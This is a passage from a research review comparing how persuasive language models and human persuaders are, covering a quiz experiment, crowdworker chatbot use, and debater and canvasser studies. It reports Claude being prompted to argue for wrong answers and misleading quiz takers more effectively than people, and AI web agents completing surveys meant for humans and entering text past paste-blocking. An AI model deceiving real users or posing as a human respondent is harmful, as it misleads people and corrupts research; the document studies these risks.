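They ran the experiment on February 10, 2025, with 1,242 participants from the United States. They paid each participant £5 for a session that lasted 29 minutes on average. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, two fifths chatted with a human persuader, and two fifths with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz takers with the most correct answers also won £10 bonuses, so following bad advice could cost them money.

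The questions came from three sets. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one, such as the Amazon with the "Oiticica" river. Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether the S&P 500 stock index would close higher.

For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Persuaders could see the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Each pair had two to three minutes per question, with instructions to take turns and write at least two messages each.

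The main measure was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. Forecasting questions had no right answer yet, so the researchers counted the answer that agreed with the trend as truthful.

| Result | Alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Compliance when steered towards the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
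| Compliance when steered towards the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when steered towards the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when steered towards the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's overall compliance rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than the human persuaders' (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). This gap understates the relative difference in their effects. Persuaders argued for each side equally often, so someone who ignored the chat would still agree with the persuader about half the time. Measured from 50%, human persuaders had an effect of 9.9 points and Claude had an effect of 17.5, about 1.8 times as large. The ratio was similar for accuracy. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in either direction, while Claude raised it by 12.2 and lowered it by 15.1.

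Most of Claude's lead came from arguing for wrong answers, where it was ahead by 10.3 points, compared with 3.5 points when it argued for right ones. The 3.5-point lead was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) once the researchers dropped 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own.

In a follow-up, 374 people chatted with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took the quiz alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. This round had no human persuaders, but it reused the first round's trivia and illusion questions. On those questions, compliance was 59.3% with human persuaders, 62.6% with DeepSeek and 67.2% with Claude. Claude's lead over DeepSeek was significant. DeepSeek's 3-point lead over people comes from comparing participants in separate rounds, and by a rough calculation it is not clearly distinguishable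 from zero. The result for Claude therefore shouldn't be generalized to other language models of that period.

### Explanations for Claude's lead

At first, the researchers pointed to Claude's longer and more complex messages, which averaged 29 words against 13 for people. Claude also wrote more messages, with 9,027 in the cleaned transcripts against 3,538 by people, from about the same number of quizzes. That is roughly 750 words per quiz for Claude and 130 for people. The real difference may be smaller, because the cleaning may have removed or merged some human messages. The instructions asked people for at least two messages per question, but the transcripts contain only one per question.

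The latest version looks more closely at how certain the messages sounded. People used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the models, and the models used more "maximizers" such as "absolutely" and "completely". In a statistical analysis, maximizers accounted for part of the models' lead. The researchers suggest that quiz takers put more trust in a partner who sounds sure.

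Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in their own conversations about policy, and it did not hold. Their models used fewer maximizers than people did but were still more persuasive, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the models' lead. They found more support for the amount of information as an explanation. Both explanations could be right for their own tasks. There is little to argue about in a three-minute chat about a trivia question, so a persuader may have little to offer beyond a confident tone, whereas 14 minutes on public policy is enough time to present dozens of facts.

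Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each question after that, while the humans' results stayed level. A three-question quiz would have produced a larger lead, and a longer quiz might have produced a smaller one. Both models used more repetitive phrasing than people, which quiz takers may have learned to discount. Quiz takers may also have noticed that some of Claude's confident answers were wrong.

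### What the bonuses settle and what they leave open

The bonuses gave the human persuaders something to gain from succeeding, which makes it harder to attribute all of Claude's lead to lack of effort. To match Claude, people from the same pool would have had to increase their effect by about three quarters, which is a lot to expect from motivation alone.

But every persuader was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The researchers considered the incentive strong because participants who wrote to them through Prolific seemed to find £10 a significant sum. Luck also strongly influenced who won, because the bonus depended on the number of successful attempts and right answers were much easier to argue for than wrong ones. At the average human success rates, a persuader who drew seven right answers to defend could expect about seven successes, while one who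 drew three could expect about five.

Pay also can't give persuaders knowledge they lack. The rules banned web searches, which kept the comparison clean but stopped persuaders from looking things up as people normally would. The software told persuaders, for example, that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*. In one conversation, Claude supported that answer by describing the painting and citing its auction price, whereas a human persuader given the same question only claimed to know Munch well.

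Some people may also have been reluctant to lie to a stranger. A £10 bonus may have overcome that reluctance in some of them but not others. Claude was told that the quiz was a game in which its partner had agreed to be misled, and that it should not apologize or add disclaimers. If some people did hold back, part of Claude's larger lead on wrong answers reflects willingness to deceive rather than skill at it.

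Claude was also limited by its prompt, which told it to be brief and casual and to make occasional typing mistakes. Even so, 91% of its partners identified it as an AI. Half of those with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, but they were no more or less compliant than those who guessed correctly.

### How many crowdworkers use chatbots

Crowdworkers can finish a tedious task with less effort by asking a chatbot for an argument. A bonus gives them a second reason to do so, because they may be more likely to win it with the chatbot's text.

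In an early study of chatbot use among crowdworkers, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study had used a language model to summarize research abstracts. They recorded the workers' keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text.

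In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, where most persuasion researchers now recruit. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that about a third of the 168 workers in a first sample used a large language model, as did 28% of the workers without restrictions in a second. Asking workers afterwards would have missed most of this use, since only 11 of the 31 who left near-certain traces, such as text copied from ChatGPT's interface, admitted it.

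More recent figures differ widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, either for admitting they used AI or for copying and pasting in ways that suggested it. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some may have been working together.

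The Prolific figure comes from four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. It doesn't show that chatbot use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because the task and the detection method both changed. The unflagged participants typically wrote about a dozen words in answer to an open question. Writing a 200-word argument is more like summarizing an abstract, and a chatbot saves more work on tasks like these. Nobody seems to have measured chatbot use in a persuasion task, so neither figure can be assumed to apply.

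Chatbot use by the human writers probably doesn't explain the earliest ties between AI and human arguments. Bai's group ran their experiments in November and December 2022, and ChatGPT only came out on November 30.

### Bans, manual review and blocked pasting

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky's group tested nine combinations of requests and technical hurdles with 720 workers. Combining a direct request with blocked pasting reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%. A vaguer request to use their own words had little effect. Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI and then flagged none of them, compared with 8% of those who weren't asked. With 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

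Schoenegger and colleagues banned AI tools and web searches under threat of exclusion and asked participants at the end whether they had complied. Such a ban tells participants what is expected, but it depends on their honesty or on a way to detect violations.

Manual review catches the obvious cases, such as the 20 debates that Salvi's group discarded. In the drone survey, two raters judged which answers were machine-written. Their judgments mostly matched the copy-and-paste data, but they flagged some human answers and missed some machine-written ones. Flagged answers were longer and more polished, so reviewers who judge by style are likely to remove some good human writers, which would lower the human baseline.

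Blocking pasting is stricter, and Hackenburg and colleagues did it for all participants, but it also removes the best clue that someone is cheating. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 28% of participants still used AI when they could not paste, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Some seem to have disabled the survey's scripts. Xu and Malkin doubt that people would retype a chatbot's answer, since that saves no time, but someone in a persuasion contest with a prize might do it to win.

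Software agents that fill in web pages by themselves are a newer problem. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three on their survey. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Claude's agent refused whenever the survey asked for responses from real people. Without that request, it often completed the survey, and its way of entering text got past the block on pasting. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 surveys despite the request for human answers. An agent in a live debate would leave few of the traces researchers have relied on so far.

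Countermeasures can also affect how well honest workers do. In the summary experiment, workers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, even in summaries that the classifier judged to be human. Trying to prevent chatbot use may therefore make the human baseline slightly weaker.

### How chatbot use shrinks a measured gap

The effect of undetected chatbot use on a comparison is easy to calculate if we assume that chatbot-written "human" texts are exactly as persuasive as the texts of the model under test. Let *M* be the model's persuasive effect, *H* the effect of people working unaided, and *c* the share of human texts that a chatbot wrote. The average human result is then a mixture:

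**measured human effect = (1 − c) × H + c × M**

Subtracting this from the model's effect gives the gap that the researchers will see:

**measured gap = M − (1 − c) × H − c × M = (1 − c) × (M − H)**

If the model's true effect is 10 points and the human effect is 5, the true lead is 5 points. With *c* = 0.3, the human average rises to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, and the measured lead falls to 3.5 points.

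A smaller gap is also harder to detect. The number of persuadees needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. The table applies some of the measured rates of chatbot use to a true lead of 5 points.

| Share of texts written by chatbots | Measured lead | Persuadees needed, compared with no chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Prolific survey, 2025) | 4.6 points | 1.2 times as many |
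| 16% (Prolific summaries with a request and blocked pasting, 2023) | 4.2 points | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 3.5 points | 2 times |
| 46% (Mechanical Turk summaries, upper estimate, 2023) | 2.7 points | 3.4 times |
| 84% (Mechanical Turk survey, 2025) | 0.8 points | about 40 times |

The bias pushes results towards a tie whichever side is really ahead. If people are better than the model, the weaker chatbot texts lower the human average, and the human lead shrinks in the same proportion. Under the formula's assumption, chatbot use can't reverse the order, and it produces an exact tie only if every supposedly human text comes from a chatbot. But it can easily make a significant difference non-significant.

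If 8% of the human persuaders had relied on a chatbot as good as Claude, Claude's measured lead of 7.6 points in the quiz would correspond to a true lead of about 8.3. Chatbot use therefore could not have produced the lead under this assumption.

Researchers who know *c*, the share of human texts written by chatbots, can correct the gap by dividing it by 1 − *c*. They have to divide the confidence interval by the same amount, so the correction doesn't make a non-significant result significant. The correction also weakens claims of equality. If a study shows equivalence to within 2 points but chatbots wrote 30% of the human texts, it has shown only that unaided people and the model are within about 2.9 points of each other.

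### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The calculation depends on the chatbot texts performing like the tested model's. If their effect is some other number, *A*, the measured gap becomes:

**measured gap = (M − H) − c × (A − H)**

Workers may use a free or older model that is less persuasive than the one under test, or weaken a good text by shortening it. They may also improve the text, for instance by asking for several drafts and combining the best parts. In the table, the true lead stays at 5 points and *c* at 0.3.

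| Chatbot-assisted human texts | Their effect (A) | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the tested model's | 10 | 3.5 points |
| From a weaker model | 7 | 4.4 points |
| Worse than the workers' own writing | 4 | 5.3 points |
| Improved by a skilled editor | 11 | 3.2 points |

In the third row, chatbot use exaggerates the model's lead instead of hiding it. This could happen in a live debate if a worker loses time copying each message into a chatbot and waiting for the reply. In the drone survey, people suspected of using AI took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not significant.

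The formula also assumes that people who use chatbots would, without them, have written arguments as persuasive as everyone else's. If mainly the weaker writers use them, the gap shrinks more. Suppose the 30% who use a chatbot would have had an effect of only 3 points without it. If the unaided average for the whole group is 5, the other 70% must average about 5.9. Replacing the weak texts with chatbot texts raises the human average to 7.1, so the model's measured lead falls from 5 points to 2.9.

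Undetected chatbot use is most misleading when researchers look for the best human persuaders. In the same example, suppose that unaided writers have an average effect of 5 points, with a between-persuader spread of 2, and that every chatbot text has an effect of 10. Out of 100 writers, 30 would score 10 using a chatbot, and on average fewer than one of the other 70 would match them. A researcher who selected the ten most persuasive people would mostly be selecting chatbot users.

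## Crowdworkers ranked against selected amateurs, champion debaters and canvassers

Researchers who select the most persuasive crowdworkers from one round of results may select people who were lucky or used a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced both risks by testing their best crowdworkers again in new conversations and by blocking pasting. They also gave the same task to champion debaters and professional canvassers, so their results are the most direct measure so far of how much less persuasive ordinary crowdworkers are than more skilled people.

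Researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees in total. The first three measured opinions. Each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a persuader or, in the control group, a non-political chat.

The software randomly assigned persuadees to a person or a language model. Across the experiments, the researchers used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three opinion experiments, they prompted the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human.

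### Five groups of human persuaders

| Group | Persuaders | Hourly pay | Notice | Paid preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | £12 | None | None | None |
| Selected crowdworkers | 87 | £24 | 4 days | None | 3 hours |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | None | None |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | 7 hours |

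The random crowdworkers were a representative sample of UK adults on Prolific.

The researchers selected the crowdworkers through a four-round tournament over three weeks. In it, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of persuadees, and those with the highest estimated persuasiveness advanced from each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. Each had held about 13 tournament conversations, which also served as practice, but the only feedback they had received was whether they had advanced.

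The 56 debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other groups had to argue those positions too. After coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for the second experiment. The 19 canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and took part in the third experiment.

The top four canvassers, debaters and selected crowdworkers in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and selected crowdworkers also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models. The debaters' bonuses averaged about £8.50 per conversation before coaching. An extra point of persuasive effect was worth roughly £1 per conversation, or nearly £20 over each debater's 18 or so conversations. The random crowdworkers had a much weaker incentive, a one-in-ten chance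 of winning £10.

### How the human baseline changes the lead

The table gives the results for the four groups without coaching. Effects and leads are in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (95% interval) | Models' lead (95% interval) | Models' effect ÷ human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 2.7 |
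| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 1.9 |
| Selected crowdworkers | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 1.6 |

These estimates pool the three opinion experiments, so the models' own effect is about 12.9 points in every row. Replacing the random crowdworkers with elite debaters cuts the lead from 8.2 points to 4.6:

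**(8.2 − 4.6) ÷ 8.2 ≈ 44%**

A study with only random crowdworkers would have found the models nearly three times as persuasive as people, while one with only debaters would have found them about 1.6 times as persuasive. The choice of baseline greatly affects the size of the models' lead but doesn't reverse it. The interval for their lead over the debaters has a lower bound of 3.1 points.

How much switching to debaters cuts the models' lead also depends on how well the models do. In the first experiment alone, the models led the debaters by 6.0 points, so their effect was about 14.3 points. Their lead over the random crowdworkers in that experiment would then be about 9.6 points, and switching to debaters would cut it by 38%. The debaters' lead over the crowdworkers is 3.6 points in both calculations.

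The selected crowdworkers did about as well as the canvassers, despite the canvassers' long experience. The 0.3-point difference between them has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, judging from the published intervals, and the two groups took part in different experiments. The debaters' lead over both groups is within a similar margin. The order of the top three groups is therefore uncertain, although all three did better than the random crowdworkers.

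The coached debaters had the largest effect of any human group, at 9.7 points (7.7 to 11.8). In the second experiment, the models led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) and were about 1.4 times as persuasive. The comparable lead from the first experiment is 6.0 points, since the 4.6 in the table is a pooled estimate.

The models also led on all ten issues and in nearly all of the 49 subgroups of persuadees. Their lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. It was about 9 points for people whose first rating was a quarter of the way up the range, and about 4 points for those three quarters of the way up. People who already agree have less room to move, so the gap would have been smaller in a study that recruited mostly sympathetic persuadees.

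### Did anyone beat the models?

A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments, with separate estimates for returning debaters before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the models' average of 13.9 points in those experiments.

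They also estimated how much persuaders within a group differ from one another. The standard deviation, pooled across the groups, was only 0.7 points. If skill follows a bell curve, about two thirds of the people in a group have a true effect within 0.7 points of the group's average. The groups' averages differ by more than that, and nobody would be close to the models.

However, this spread is hard to measure with so few conversations per person. Judging from the published intervals, persuadees' second ratings varied by about 20 points around what their first ratings would predict. A coached debater held about 25 conversations, so their average has a standard error of 20 ÷ √25 = 4 points. The analysis allows for this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group's average, by the same formula as for Anthropic's writers:

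**0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 4²) ≈ 0.03**

A debater who scored 10 points above the coached average would get an estimate only 0.3 points above it. This is why the highest estimate, 9.9, is barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7, and why it is a poor guide to how good the best debater really was.

The researchers repeated the analysis without pulling the estimates together, and three of the 318 people were then more persuasive than the models at the 5% significance level. If everyone were exactly as persuasive as the models, chance would produce about 16 such results, so three is no evidence that anyone was more persuasive. But most people were much less persuasive than the models, so by a rough calculation chance would produce only about one. One or two of the three may have been unusually good, but the data don't show which.

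The conclusion that no exceptional individual would match the models therefore depends largely on the estimated spread in true effects between individuals. The best of 43 coached debaters would have a true effect of about 11.2 points if the spread were 0.7 points, but about 14.1, level with the models, if it were 2 points. A spread of 2 points is plausible, because the researchers put the chance that a new selected crowdworker would beat the models at 0.09%, which implies a spread of about that size in that group. For the debaters before coaching, they estimated a spread of exactly zero, so they substituted the pooled figure.

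No individual reliably beat the models, but the results don't rule out a rare debater who could match them. Measuring one person's effect to within 2 points would take about 400 conversations, or more than 90 hours of chatting.

A comparison with an older model was closer. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21. The five people above it averaged only about five debates each, so luck may have helped some of them. The study also had raters decide who won, which is different from measuring whether the debates changed anyone's opinion.

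### Skill, practice and pay

The groups differed in pay, advance notice and practice as well as skill, so their order doesn't reflect ability alone. The finding that the models were ahead still holds, because they also beat the people with the most preparation. But these differences make it harder to say why random crowdworkers were such a weak baseline. They may have been less able than the others or just had worse conditions.

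Hourly pay alone doesn't explain the ranking. The canvassers earned more than four times as much per hour as the debaters but had a somewhat smaller effect. They had no paid preparation, no practice on the chat platform and no bonus for each conversation, so they might have been more persuasive under the debaters' conditions.

Coaching is a better test, because the same people did the task before and after it. The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and see its prompt. It also showed their old conversations, with the measured change in the persuadee's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters gained 1.0 point after coaching, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Further preparation may therefore add little for people who are already experienced and well prepared, though it could add more for a crowdworker who starts with none.

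The gap between selected and random crowdworkers, 2.5 points, looks like the effect of choosing skilled people. But a tournament can only select for skill to the extent that its scores reflect it. With 13 conversations per person, the standard error of a score is about 20 ÷ √13 ≈ 5.5 points. On a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If we treat the tournament as a single round, the real gain in skill from selecting that tenth is:

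**expected gain = 1.75 × spread² ÷ √(spread² + 5.5²)**

| Assumed spread in skill among the 1,154 crowdworkers | Expected gain from selection |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 2 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 points | 2.5 points |

With the pooled spread of 0.7 points, selection would explain almost none of the 2.5-point gap. It would explain about half with a spread of 2 points, and all of it only with a spread of around 3. The gap is uncertain by nearly 2 points, so a smaller spread might be enough.

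Practice, notice and better pay are plausible explanations for the rest. The tournament may also have favored people who were willing to keep coming back, and such people may try harder. If these explanations are right, researchers could raise a crowdworker baseline considerably without finding more talented people, by giving ordinary crowdworkers a few hours of practice and a stake in the result. To test this, researchers would need to give randomly chosen crowdworkers the same practice and pay as the selected ones.

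### Models held to a debater's pace

The second experiment also tested how much of the models' advantage came from throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, by making the models match the debaters' pace in one condition. Without that limit, the models' messages were more than five times as long and arrived almost instantly.

Delaying a reply is easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

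**new target = (desired average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)**

For example, suppose the desired average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through data collection. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. This method matches only average length, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter. The constrained models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, compared with 59 words and 110 seconds for the coached debaters.

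Under these limits, the models tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is far better evidence of a tie than the GPT-3 policy-message study provides. An equivalence test shows that the models and debaters are equal to within about 1.4 points, or 14% of the coached debaters' effect. In the GPT-3 study, the same test for the smoking ban passed only with a margin of more than half of the crowdworkers' effect.

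Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes the experiment as adding help for the debaters and handicaps for the models until the two sides matched. That description is fair, and it limits what can be concluded from the tie, since nobody running a persuasion campaign would make a model wait a minute and a half before replying. The constraint does help show where the models' lead came from. It reduced their effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), about as much as their whole lead over the coached debaters.

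The researchers didn't test the constrained models against random crowdworkers, but comparing across experiments gives a rough idea of the likely result. The constrained models tied with the coached debaters, so their effect was about 9.7 points.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | Constrained models' lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 4.7 | About 5.0 | Cross-study inference |
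| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | About 2.8 | Cross-study inference |
| Selected crowdworkers | 7.2 | About 2.5 | Cross-study inference |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | About 1.4 | Cross-study inference |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 0.0 | Measured |

The inferred leads are uncertain by about ±2.5 points, and more if the persuadees in the different experiments weren't comparable. Only the lead over random crowdworkers is clearly above zero. Even at a debater's pace, the models would probably have been about twice as persuasive as random crowdworkers. Throughput would then explain a little under half of the models' advantage over crowdworkers and all of their advantage over coached debaters.

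Crowdworkers may have written less than the debaters, so models held to the crowdworkers' pace might have done worse. But the comparison suggests that slow typing wasn't the crowdworkers' only disadvantage. They had no advance notice of the topics, so they may have known less about the issues or chosen weaker arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets a persuader present more information. The unconstrained models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained ones about 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Constraining the models also lowered persuadees' ratings of argument strength, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they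 enjoyed the conversation fell roughly half as much.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the tie. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than the models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Skilled debaters may persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing the ones that matter most to the person they are talking to.

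In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the other human conversations, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers prompted to explain what individual donations achieve.

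Canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus compared with the control group, and Claude raised them by 21.3%. Claude's lead of 14.7 percentage points (11.3 to 18.1) came mostly from larger donations by those who gave, and partly from persuading more people to give. Linch thinks the researchers overstated this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. The experiment had no crowdworkers, so it can't show how far below the canvassers they would have been.

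In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. Among the 2,782 who answered the opinion questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect of either Claude or the canvassers on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

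### Text chats with paid strangers

All the conversations took place by text. That probably handicapped the experts more than the crowdworkers, since competitive debaters normally speak aloud and canvassers usually meet people face to face. Canvassers did no better than selected crowdworkers, but this is weak evidence about how the two would compare in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that richer formats may not be much more persuasive. In one study, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in another, attentive listening during video calls did not increase persuasion.

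The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend, doctor or local organizer can draw on trust that none of them had, so a baseline of such persuaders might be much higher for some decisions. Even an ordinary person may move people who know them by far more than the 4.7 points measured for the random crowdworkers.

Finally, the researchers paid persuadees about £12 an hour to take part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. A canvasser has to get passers-by to stop and listen, but in these experiments the persuadee was already waiting in the chat. The experiments therefore didn't test one of the skills that separate professionals from amateurs, and they removed one of the main obstacles a chatbot would face.

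Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, interprets the results as showing that the best models now beat "the best humans we can find", but sees no evidence of a similar effect outside experiments. The first claim goes somewhat beyond what the experiments support. The debaters had earned their titles by impressing judges in spoken debates, and the canvassers all came from one country's fundraising industry. Neither group had been chosen for their ability to change strangers' opinions by text. The selected crowdworkers had been chosen for this ability, but from a pool of amateurs and on the basis of 13 conversations each.

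Linch accepts that the models outperformed professionals in these experiments, but roughly estimates that current AI systems fall between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in general. This estimate covers a much wider range of abilities, including building relationships and influencing large audiences. Linch bases it more on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world than on experiments. It doesn't contradict the lab results, because a 14-minute text chat tests only a small part of what professional persuaders do.

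## What a match with crowdworkers can and cannot support

People have used ties between models and crowdworkers to support claims ranging from modest (a model writes as persuasively as someone doing a short paid task) to alarming (AI could change public opinion on a large scale). These claims need different evidence, and crowdworkers are the right comparison for only some of them. People often move from a narrow claim to a broad one without new evidence.

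### From untrained writers to "humans"

In the case of the 2024 Anthropic study, much of the drift happened within the company's own report.

| Where the wording appeared | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Report, limitations | The human writers "aren't experts in persuasion" | – |
| Report, introduction | Claude 3 Opus's arguments "don't statistically differ" in persuasiveness from human-written ones | No mention of the writers' lack of training |
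| Report, findings | Opus is "roughly as persuasive as humans" | A failure to find a difference became a similarity, and a comparison of texts became a comparison of abilities |
| News headline | "Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans" | "Roughly" disappeared, and one model became several |

The headline is from Axios, whose article warned that the topics were less polarized than most and that lab results might not transfer to the real world, but didn't mention that the writers were untrained. Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* reported that the human arguments had scored highest, but called them "consistently" the most persuasive, which overstates a lead that could be noise. An accurate headline would have said that Claude's short arguments scored close to those of untrained writers.

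### Ordinary people and newer models

That narrower claim still needs an equivalence margin, human texts that chatbots didn't write, and similar readers for both kinds of argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that, in Anthropic's study, people who read human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than those who read the models' arguments. If people respond differently once they know the task, some of the measured gap between Opus and the writers could come from this difference in readers.

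The claim that models match ordinary people now understates how persuasive models are in live conversation. The models that Hackenburg's group tested in 2025 and 2026 were almost three times as persuasive as randomly recruited crowdworkers. The 2022 and 2024 studies that found ties tested models that companies have since replaced.

The claim that newer models persuade better than older ones doesn't need a human baseline, because it compares models with one another. AISI and its academic partners compared 19 models in experiments with more than 76,000 participants. Such a comparison does need a fair choice of prompts. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues gave four models either a plain request to persuade or an instruction to rely on information. With the plain request, GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17.4. With the information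 prompt, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 points and Claude's rose to 20.3. The margins of error are wide, but a study that used only one of these prompts could have ranked either model first, depending on the prompt.

### Replacing a campaign's writers

Whether a model could replace the writers in an influence campaign depends on whom the campaign would otherwise hire. A rough tie with crowdworkers is strong evidence that the model could replace amateurs, because it is also much cheaper and doesn't run out of time. To show that it could replace professionals, a study would have to compare it with professional work.

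Campaign advertisements are one such yardstick. Two papers from overlapping teams at Yale compared them with chatbots, and reached different results:

| Experiment | Human message | Chatbots' lead, in percentage points | Median words written by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3-minute video | About 0 | 258 |
| Early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30- to 60-second ads on three issues | −0.1 | 281 |
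| August 2025, four models | 30- to 60-second ad on one issue | 6.8 | 614 |

The first two rows come from the 2025 paper. In the second experiment, the ads were slightly ahead on the full five-point scale, by 0.059 points (p = 0.018). The third row comes from the 2026 paper, which covers 19,145 participants across two experiments. An ad in favor of in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by 13.5 points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The chatbots' 6.8-point lead has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

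Gains in general abilities may have made the models more persuasive, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but the chatbots in the later experiment also wrote more than twice as much, under different prompts. Hackenburg's group found that slowing models down and shortening their messages removed much of their advantage, so the extra text alone could account for part of the change.

The evidence against the ads is also narrower than the number of participants suggests, because the only direct comparison in which models beat an ad involves one ad on one issue. The August experiment was supposed to include a second ad, against raising the minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page instead because of a technical fault. The researchers used an estimate of 9.7 points from the 2025 paper and adjusted it for differences between the two samples, which lowered it to 5.9. The chatbots' effect on that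 issue was 13.6 points, so the adjustment nearly doubled their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7. In the November experiment, which tested newer models, the researchers left out the human condition because the earlier models had already beaten it.

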